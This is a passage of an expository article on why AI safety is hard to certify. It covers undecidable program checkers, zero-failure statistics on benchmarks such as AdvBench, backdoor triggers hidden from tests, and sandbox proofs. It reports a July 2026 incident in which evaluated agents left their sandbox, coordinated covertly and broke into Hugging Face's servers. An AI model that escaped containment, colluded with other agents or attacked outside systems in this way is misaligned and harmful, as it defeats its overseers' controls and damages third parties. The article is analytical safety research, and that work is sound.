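One could reply that real programs have time limits. If a program may run for at most $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can run it for $T$ steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and see whether it performs the forbidden operation. That makes the question decidable. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program. For any such checker $D$, Pérez-Acle constructs a program $d_T$ that works as follows:

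1. It runs $D$ on its own text and the limit $T$, without any visible action.
2. If the verdict is "permitted", it performs the forbidden operation. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing.

If the verdict came early enough for $d_T$ to act on it within the limit, the verdict would be wrong. An always-correct checker $D$ must therefore take so long that $d_T$ runs out of time. Doubling the limit adds only about one bit to the text of $d_T$ but roughly doubles the time $D$ needs.

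Pérez-Acle describes the required running time as essentially the whole budget, but the theorem allows for a constant factor that depends on the checker and on how efficiently one program can run another. The theorem rules out an always-correct checker whose running time depends mainly on the program's length, but not one that uses a tenth of the budget.

In a simulation with no such overhead, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.

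Limiting memory instead of time has a similar effect. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so after $2^m$ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. For $m = 300$ that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps, and for some programs, a checker that is always correct must take a number of steps proportional to that.

These bounds do not apply to a checker that may abstain, since it can quickly answer "don't know" to $d_T$. Coin flips do not help a checker that must be right with probability at least two-thirds on every program, because a deterministic procedure could work through the possible flips and find the more probable answer.

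### Random programs

Each of these hard cases was designed to defeat a particular checker. To see how often ordinary programs are hard to check, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple computer, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Longer programs took longer to reveal a violation, so the test did worst on programs of 24 instructions.

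| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that the test wrongly permitted |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% at 24 instructions |
| 16 | 2.9% at 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% at 24 instructions |
| 64 | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | None |

At every length, half of the unsafe programs had performed the forbidden operation by step 6. A fairly short test thus catches nearly every unsafe random program. However, it is easy to delay a violation on purpose. One of Pérez-Acle's designed programs counts down from $d$ and then performs the forbidden operation at step $2d+3$, so with $d = 63$ it passes a 128-step test.

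The confidentiality test wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length, and running the test longer did not change this share. Each of the 5,434 programs that wrongly failed at 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

These rates probably overstate how well testing works. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose true status the reference methods could not settle. Programs that keep running without stopping or repeating themselves are hard to settle, and they are also the kind most likely to defeat a short test. Random programs also differ from code that an AI system writes for a purpose. If the system is trying to get past the gatekeeper and knows how it works, the programs written to defeat the checker are a better guide.

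### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A gatekeeper can do useful work without judging every program correctly. Let $P$ be the permitted programs and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It then needs a set $A$ of programs to admit such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this condition exactly when some decidable $A$ does. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable $A$ is enough. In a simple example, the obligatory programs are those with only two instructions, which load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these programs from their text, and they all satisfy the three requirements.

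Some systems in everyday use already work like this. The Linux kernel has a verifier for small extension programs, called eBPF programs. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

How many safe programs a list leaves out depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a simple type and admitted only those that did not contain the forbidden operation. This list included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For a similar confidentiality list, which admitted only machines that published nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, no suitable list exists.

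Rule-writers can also rephrase a requirement so that a visible action establishes compliance. For example, "On this input, the program writes to the audit log before it changes any file" is confirmable, because if the log entry comes first, nothing the program does later can change that order. This guarantee is weaker than a prohibition, since the program may still do harm after writing the entry.

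### Systems that change themselves

A certificate for one version of a system need not cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm could determine in advance if a safety property will survive when a program rewrites itself. A computable rule $\Phi$ turns each program $x$ into its next version $\Phi(x)$, and what the next version computes depends only on what the current one computes. The theorem concerns the set

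$$\{x : x \text{ is safe} \iff \Phi(x) \text{ is safe}\}.$$

Whether a program belongs to this set depends only on what it computes, so by Rice's theorem the set is undecidable if it contains some programs but not all. Gumbau Mezquita meets this condition by assuming that the silent program is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that some safe program becomes unsafe.

The first assumption suits a rule that requires the program to answer, but not a prohibition, because the silent program obeys a prohibition. This is easy to fix, since the proof needs only one program whose status changes and one whose status does not. A more important limitation is that the set also contains unsafe programs that remain unsafe, while a developer usually wants to know whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe.

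Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can decide this either does not follow, as one of the paper's own examples shows. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will not stay safe" is always right.

The conclusion is true for other rewriting rules. Suppose the requirement prohibits an operation, and the rewrite replaces every answer of 1 with that operation. A program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and answers 1 once it finds one is certainly safe now. Its next version is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so no algorithm can predict for every such program whether the next version will be safe.

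A system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate, so Gumbau Mezquita's broader claim that it must first stop changing is too strong. If someone proves that the rewriting rule never produces a version capable of the forbidden operation, that proof covers all later versions, however much their other behaviour changes.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that must decide whether a proposed update improves an agent. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. If the current program scores 0, a proposed replacement can contain the gate's code and output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Any gate that always gives an answer is then wrong about this proposal. The same trick defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals.

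With limits on running time and on the number of proposals, the gate can reliably find improvements, but only as measured by the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true score. A developer who approves each update based on a short evaluation could in principle approve every update in such a chain.

### One program, or one neural network

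These impossibility results all concern methods that must work for an infinite class of programs, so they do not show that any particular program is impossible to certify. For a single program, either a method that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct, but it is hard to know which. Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program unless someone proves the conjecture. Strictly speaking, if the conjecture is true, a rulebook with the single entry "admit this program" makes no mistakes, but nobody yet has grounds to rely on it. Many programs encode no such open problem, and engineers can prove some of them safe.

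A neural network with fixed weights and a maximum input length is further still from the theorems' assumptions. It has finitely many possible inputs and processes each with a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always stops. Trying every input would show whether any input produces a given output, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search settles such questions for any one finite structure. This search is infeasible in practice because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens.

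That number rules out exhaustive testing, but not a shorter argument from the network's structure, like the one that GPT-2 cannot process audio. Pérez-Acle's bound on checking time doesn't rule out such an argument either. The bound means that every always-correct checker is slow on some program, but it doesn't limit how quickly a particular network could be checked.

The theorems become relevant again when the network writes programs that something else runs. Pérez-Acle suggests asking whether the programming language can express any computation with no fixed time limit, whether the rule concerns visible behaviour, and whether every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. If all three answers are yes, no gatekeeper can certify all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. A developer can avoid this by restricting the language or by installing a monitor that blocks the forbidden operation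 when a program attempts it.

Both a monitor and a gatekeeper that watches for violations have to recognise the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle treats that operation as a single well-defined event and notes that this is not a model of harm. Deleting a protected file is such an event, but giving a novice useful advice on making a pathogen is not, because the harm depends on what the person already knows and does next. For that kind of behaviour, even the claim that every violation is confirmable needs a test for harm that a machine can carry out.

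## What a test with no failures proves: the statistics of a 520-prompt benchmark

The gatekeeper's certificates had to rule out a violation altogether. Developers often make the weaker claim that a model rarely produces harmful results, which a finite number of tests can support at a chosen confidence level. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, we can use elementary probability to calculate an upper limit on its harm rate at that confidence level.

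### The bound for zero failures

Count each harmful result as a failure, and suppose that every trial fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is then

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 299$, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.0495. So after 299 clean trials, either the true failure rate is below 1% or the evaluators have seen a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. With 298 trials, the chance is still just above 5%.

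After $n$ trials with no failures, evaluators can rule out any failure rate $p$ for which $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, or equivalently $n\ln(1-p) \le -3.00$. Since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the remaining rates are those below about $3/n$, an approximation called the rule of three. For 520 clean trials the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. A rate just under that would still mean about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of the same kind.

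The 95% describes the method. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, evaluators who follow this rule will wrongly clear it less than 5% of the time, but they can't conclude that a model they clear has a 95% chance of having a rate below 1%. The bound also covers only failures that the grader recognises. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound for 520 trials doubles to about 1.15%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies the exact version of this bound to a model's answers to a single prompt, and contrasts it with a lower bound that needs no confidence level. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of that answer. If a search finds two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0003, the harm rate for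 that prompt is at least 0.0004. Further searching can raise this figure but never lower it. Further testing can weaken the upper bound, however, since one failure on trial 521 would raise it from 0.57% to about 0.91%.

### What counts as a trial

Authors of benchmarks often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, estimates the loss of information with a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth roughly

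$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274, which is no longer enough to rule out a rate of 1%. If all the prompts in a group always had the same result, they would be worth 52, and the limit would be 5.6%.

Testing one answer per prompt can also miss failures, because a model can refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), five safety-trained models each received 313 harmful requests. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 random samples per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of requests got at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

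An automatic judge scored these answers. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer after 10,000 samples each. The shares after 10,000 samples are therefore less certain than they look.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate how often such rare events occur with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered model was. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling.

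Reports can mix counts of prompts with counts of answers. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers per prompt. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful case. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is the one that matters to users.

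### From single attempts to a long campaign

A low success rate per attempt may not be reassuring if an agent can try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, who split a task into four milestones and ran each model ten times from a prepared state at each milestone. Two Gemini models each failed all forty runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a deployed agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%.

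The number of attempts the record covers depends on how much progress a failure erases. An attempt here is one try at one milestone. The record covers 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Forty clean runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that starts over after each failure will rarely get the four successes in a row it needs, while an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total.

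Both figures depend on the assumption that the success rate from the prepared states is at least as high as the rate in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test doesn't check this assumption, and a hidden common cause can make it false. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns some condition makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails. Single attempts then succeed 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing two milestones in two attempts would be 0.25%, but here it is 5%.

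### Stopping early and testing for several capabilities

Evaluators must set the stopping rule before they see results. If they run 299 trials, find a failure, run another 299 and report only the batch with no failures, the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% failure rate nearly doubles, to 9.7%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, propose a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each trial and stops once it reaches a level set in advance. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. This reduction cannot apply to the minimum of 299 clean trials, because a rule that always cleared a model after fewer would too often clear one whose true success rate is 1%. The reduction has to come from larger designs, such as tests that tolerate an occasional success. A fixed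 test that allows one success needs 473 trials.

Testing for several capabilities also raises the chance of a false clearance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. For ten capabilities and a total error of 5%, each test gets 0.5%, and ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 528 clean trials per capability, slightly more than a 520-prompt list provides. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also found that several widely cited evaluations are too small to support the thresholds implied by policy claims about them.

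### How far a clean record should change a belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable one, and calculates how much each result should shift the odds between them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For a clean record with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005,

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

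An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%, partly because the rates are close together. Comparing 0.001 with a rate of zero would give a ratio of 0.59.

One failure in 520 trials gives a ratio of 1.54 and raises the probability of the higher rate to about 61%. The table gives both ratios for other rates, each compared with half that rate. Ratios below 1 favour the lower rate.

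| Higher rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.00001 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 0.00133. The clean record then divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.41, and the failure multiplies them by the same amount. The failure is the stronger evidence when the harm is rarer. For more common harms, Kaur finds that the clean record is stronger, and gives the example of a 1% rate, where it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But in that example both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 trials. The two results point in opposite directions only when the higher rate is below about 0.0027.

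These ratios measure how often a model fails. One confirmed failure is enough to show that the model can produce the harmful output at all.

Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget the *evidential ceiling*. For evidence of safety, a clean record on the largest affordable test reaches this ceiling. Suppose evaluators can afford $N$ trials and want a clean record to multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less. If the acceptable rate is $r$ times the elevated one, they can do this only for elevated rates above about

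$$p_{\min} = \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 trials, $\tau = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, the boundary is $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one in 72,000. For harms rarer than this, even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of catastrophic harm is this rare, since the rates are largely unmeasured.

The boundary also depends on the price of a trial. Many developers could afford far more than 100,000 short answers, but AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each on average, so 100,000 of them would cost about $1 million.

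The right value of $\tau$ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a clean record must cut those odds to one in 100. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 clean trials for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

### A sharper procedure or a longer list

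A harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure as well as the model. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Each independent failure to elicit harm multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

A red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, might find a failure with probability $q_1 = 0.9$ if the model is unsafe and $q_0 = 0.1$ if it is safe. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts with failure rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 per prompt would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. Both pairs of rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.

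A procedure with a high success rate can still be uninformative. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.85$, five failed campaigns together lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6, and if the two rates are equal, failed campaigns provide no evidence about the model. Readers need both rates to interpret a failed campaign, and developers who report only how often their attacks succeed give them just one.

To measure $q_1$, evaluators can run the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. They could use a password-locked model, as long as the people running the procedure don't know the password. The estimate would be too high if the capability is harder to elicit from the real model than from the reference model. Estimating $q_0$ is more difficult because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

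Here, the whole campaign is one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, counting them as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or random seed.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites, five of which are in the table. The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the same harm rates for every suite, so it doesn't measure their quality.

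| Suite | Prompts | 95% limit after a clean record | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% |

All eight suites except XSTest have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, each suite has between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

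As Kaur also cautions, a perfect score on two of the benchmarks in the table, XSTest and SafetyBench, would put no limit on how often a model gives harmful answers. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

The test prompts must also resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use. Attackers' requests may be much more like the benchmark prompts, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of them to check.

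### Average performance in many environments

If evaluators know how deployment situations differ from test situations, they can correct for the difference. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) derives how many tests this takes when a model will serve several environments, each with its own mix of questions.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's questions are medical and 20% concern coding, while a software firm has the opposite mix. An evaluator can draw half the test questions from each subject. To estimate the hospital's error rate, the evaluator weights each medical answer by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and each coding answer by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. Swapping the weights gives the estimate for the firm, so the evaluator can use one set of tests for both.

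Large weights make an estimate noisier. For an environment $p_i$ and a test mix $q$, Wu and colleagues measure this cost by

$$\chi^2(p_i\|q) = \sum_z \frac{(p_i(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)},$$

where $z$ runs over the kinds of question. In the example it is 0.36 for both environments. The *χ²-radius* $V$ is the worst cost over all environments when the evaluator has chosen the best possible test mix. To estimate the average error in all $m$ environments to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to use a number of tests proportional to

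$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the $m$ environments have no questions in common, $V = m-1$, and the evaluator gains nothing over testing each one separately. If each environment draws evenly from half of the possible kinds of question, a uniform test mix keeps $V$ at 1 or less regardless of $m$, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of $m$. Wu and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds, though the one involving $V$ assumes that no environment gives any rare input much more weight than the test mix does.

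The guarantee holds for any model because it comes from random sampling. It requires the evaluator to know each environment's mix, which developers rarely know for future misuse. It also bounds an average to within $\varepsilon$, so an evaluator who accepts an error of one percentage point could miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 uses.

### Correctness on every case

Wu and colleagues then ask whether tests can count all of a model's failures when the model could be any Boolean circuit up to a certain size. A Boolean circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes $n$ bits as input and, here, outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evaluator runs $T$ tests and must estimate the number of failures to within $M$.

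1. Toss a coin. On heads, use a circuit that never fails. On tails, choose a random block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs and use a circuit that fails on exactly those.
2. On tails, the tests hit the block with probability at most about $T(2M+1)/2^n$. If $T$ is small enough to keep this below one quarter, then at least three times out of four all the answers are clean.
3. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both circuits. One has no failures and the other has $2M+1$, so no estimate is within $M$ of both.
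4. The evaluator is therefore wrong with probability at least $\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{8}$, even if each test depends on earlier answers.

The failing circuit is small because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. With 40-bit inputs and $M = 1{,}000$, about 137 million tests are not enough. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound. The 2,001 failures are about two in a billion of all inputs, so 299 clean random tests still correctly support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that the model never fails. Unlike undecidability, this limit applies even to programs that always stop, and testing every input would overcome it.

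A finite set of tests can certify every case if the evaluator knows enough about the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a model is known to compute some parity function, a wrong one would pass 20 random tests less than once in a million times. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for large language models. Wu and colleagues prove their impossibility result only for circuits, but they expect it to extend to neural networks.

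### Triggers outside the tests

Users may also rarely encounter a block of failures that random tests miss. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers the more dangerous case of a trigger that is rare in tests but common in deployment. For example, developers might hardly ever test a self-driving car in snow, and a customer might then use it in a snowy region.

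Let the trigger appear in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a share $\delta$ of deployment inputs, and let $L$ be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. A safe model and an unsafe one behave identically unless the trigger appears. After $m$ random tests, any estimate of the harm in deployment has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

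$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and 100 tests, there is a 90% chance that no test contains the trigger, and the bound on the error is about 0.11. For a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests (Srivastava gives 2,996), ten times as many as for a trigger with a 1% share.

Srivastava also covers evaluators who choose each test based on earlier answers. If the trigger is spread randomly over all inputs, every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting it, so adapting the tests doesn't help. But the trigger is then equally rare in deployment, on average, so the guaranteed error is much smaller, about 0.0002 with the numbers above.

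The gap can reach its maximum when whoever supplies the deployment inputs knows a secret. In Srivastava's construction, each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only when a secret function turns one part into the other. The supplier can produce such pairs at will and puts one in every deployment input, while an evaluator has almost no chance of guessing one. A password-locked model with a long random password works the same way. This is a worst-case result, and Srivastava notes that it doesn't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

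Liu (2026) argues in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* that if some deployment situations can't arise in the evaluation, an unsafe AI agent can behave like a safe one in every test and fail only in those situations. No number of tests will then distinguish the two. To certify an agent for deployment from test results, Liu therefore requires a further assumption, called a bridge, that links the tested situations to the others.

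One way to make test results more informative about deployment is to test more conditions, for instance by driving the car in snow. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains. It applies if the agent's behaviour depends only on chance and on cues that the evaluators recorded. Let $c$ be the harm rate that comes from cues seen in testing, weighted by how often each occurs in deployment, and let $u$ be the share of deployment with cues never seen in testing. The true rate then lies between $c$ and $c+u$. If $c$ is 0.1% and 2% of journeys involve untested weather, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%, and more tests in good weather won't narrow this range.

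A developer can also restrict the system. If the car won't drive in snow, and its snow detector works, how it would handle snow no longer matters. Knowing that a model computes a parity function is a different kind of restriction, because the tested answers then constrain the untested ones.

A third kind of bridge is trusted evidence from outside the model's behaviour. Srivastava proposes a probe that reads the model's internal signals and flags inputs that activate the trigger. This requires a sample of real deployment inputs and known error rates for the probe. The paper gives the number of samples needed, but its correction for the probe's mistakes is generally exact only when the probe flags half of all inputs. For a rare trigger, the corrected estimate would still mix the harm from triggered inputs with the harm from ordinary ones.

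## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: tests of a sandbox compared with proof

Evaluators run dangerous models inside sandboxes, and they usually rely on tests to show that the sandboxes can contain them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it "had tested and validated this sandbox".

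### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full capability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

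Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. It locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

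Generous elicitation seems to have made the breach more likely. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the others. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent stuck on an impossible task can use its remaining tokens to look for weaknesses in its surroundings.

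### What the tests had established

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, argue that testing the sandbox could not establish what OpenAI needed, that nothing would ever escape, because each passed test settled only its own case. In July, the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a way that no test had covered.

A sandbox can block forbidden actions whether or not the program inside it is safe, but only if those actions pass through it. Kang and Kim point out that the developer still needs a universal claim that the sandbox controls every path out. If engineers can list all the paths, they can check each one. In July, a service that the agents were allowed to use gave them a path that the sandbox did not control.

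Kang and Kim are too generous in describing the sandbox as a system with a clean record. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first reached the internet by an unintended route on May 26, and an internal team noticed disallowed access at about that time. A witness to escape therefore existed six weeks before the breach. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it had identified and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. The repairs had changed the system, so the old witness no longer proved that it could be escaped, but closing the known routes did not prove that there were no others. Part of the failure was therefore in how OpenAI handled evidence it already had, which no theorem about testing accounts for.

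### Proposer Independence

OpenAI could have used a stronger model to search the sandbox for flaws before relying on it. Kang and Kim's Proposer Independence result concerns how far we can trust such a search when it finds no flaws.

In this setting, a proposer suggests candidate attacks and a verifier tests each one. The search returns "yes" at the first attack that works, and "no" if it uses up its budget without finding one. The proposer may be a simple list or a model trained on every known exploit, as long as a computer can calculate each candidate and the size of the budget.

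Every "yes" is correct because the verifier has checked a witness. A better proposer produces more "yes" answers within the same budget. Suppose a program breaks the rule only on input 7,000,000. A search that tries inputs in order and stops after a million will miss it, but a model that has read the code might try it among its first ten.

All the errors are therefore among the "no" answers. For prohibitions like those in the gatekeeper section, no algorithm can decide which programs are unsafe, and it follows that the search wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many unsafe programs:

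1. Suppose it were wrong about only finitely many.
2. Put those programs in a table, and answer "yes" whenever one of them comes up.
3. The corrected search would now be right about every program, so it would decide which programs are unsafe, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the proposer is, so training a better one cannot remove the limit. Searching without a budget doesn't help either, because the search then never ends when the program is safe.

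The theorem doesn't establish how common the errors are. Infinitely many programs can still be a tiny share of all programs, and a good proposer might find the flaws in nearly all the software that people use. As with red-team campaigns, a strong search that finds nothing is better evidence than a weak one, but the sandbox may later face an even stronger one.

Kang and Kim compare this with AI systems that search for mathematical proofs, which use the same loop of proposer and verifier. When such a search fails, the mathematician loses only the effort spent on it, because nobody takes the failure to mean that no proof exists. But a developer who finds no way out of a sandbox goes on to use it, even though one may exist.

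### How a finite proof can cover every run

A proof can cover infinitely many runs without checking each one. It usually relies on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every possible step, and rules out the violation.

A counter starts at 0 and must never exceed 10. At each step it receives either "add" or "reset". "Reset" returns it to 0. "Add" raises it by 2, unless it is at exactly 10, where it stays. There are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, possible sequences of 100 inputs, so nobody could test them all.

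The obvious property to try is "the counter is at most 10", but this doesn't survive every step, because "add" would take a counter at 9 to 11. The counter never actually reaches 9, so the invariant has to include the reason. "The counter is even and at most 10" works:

1. At the start, the counter is 0, which is even and at most 10.
2. "Reset" gives 0, and "add" leaves 10 unchanged. Any other even number below 10 is at most 8, so adding 2 gives an even number that is at most 10.
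3. A number that is at most 10 does not exceed 10.

Since the property holds at the start and no step can break it, it holds after any number of steps, whatever the inputs. If a programmer changed the 2 to a 3, the second check would correctly fail, because the counter could then go from 0 to 3, 6, 9 and 12.

Engineers have verified real software in this way, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. Finding an invariant is the difficult part, because it is itself a search for a witness and engineers have no rule for when to give up. An unsafe program has no such proof, and neither do some safe programs within a given theory. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

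### Four conditions on a proved certificate

An accepted proof guarantees a deployed system's safety only if four conditions hold. The counter shows what can go wrong when each one fails.

| Condition | What could go wrong with the counter |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound: it accepts only valid proofs | A faulty checker accepts a "proof" for the version that adds 3 |
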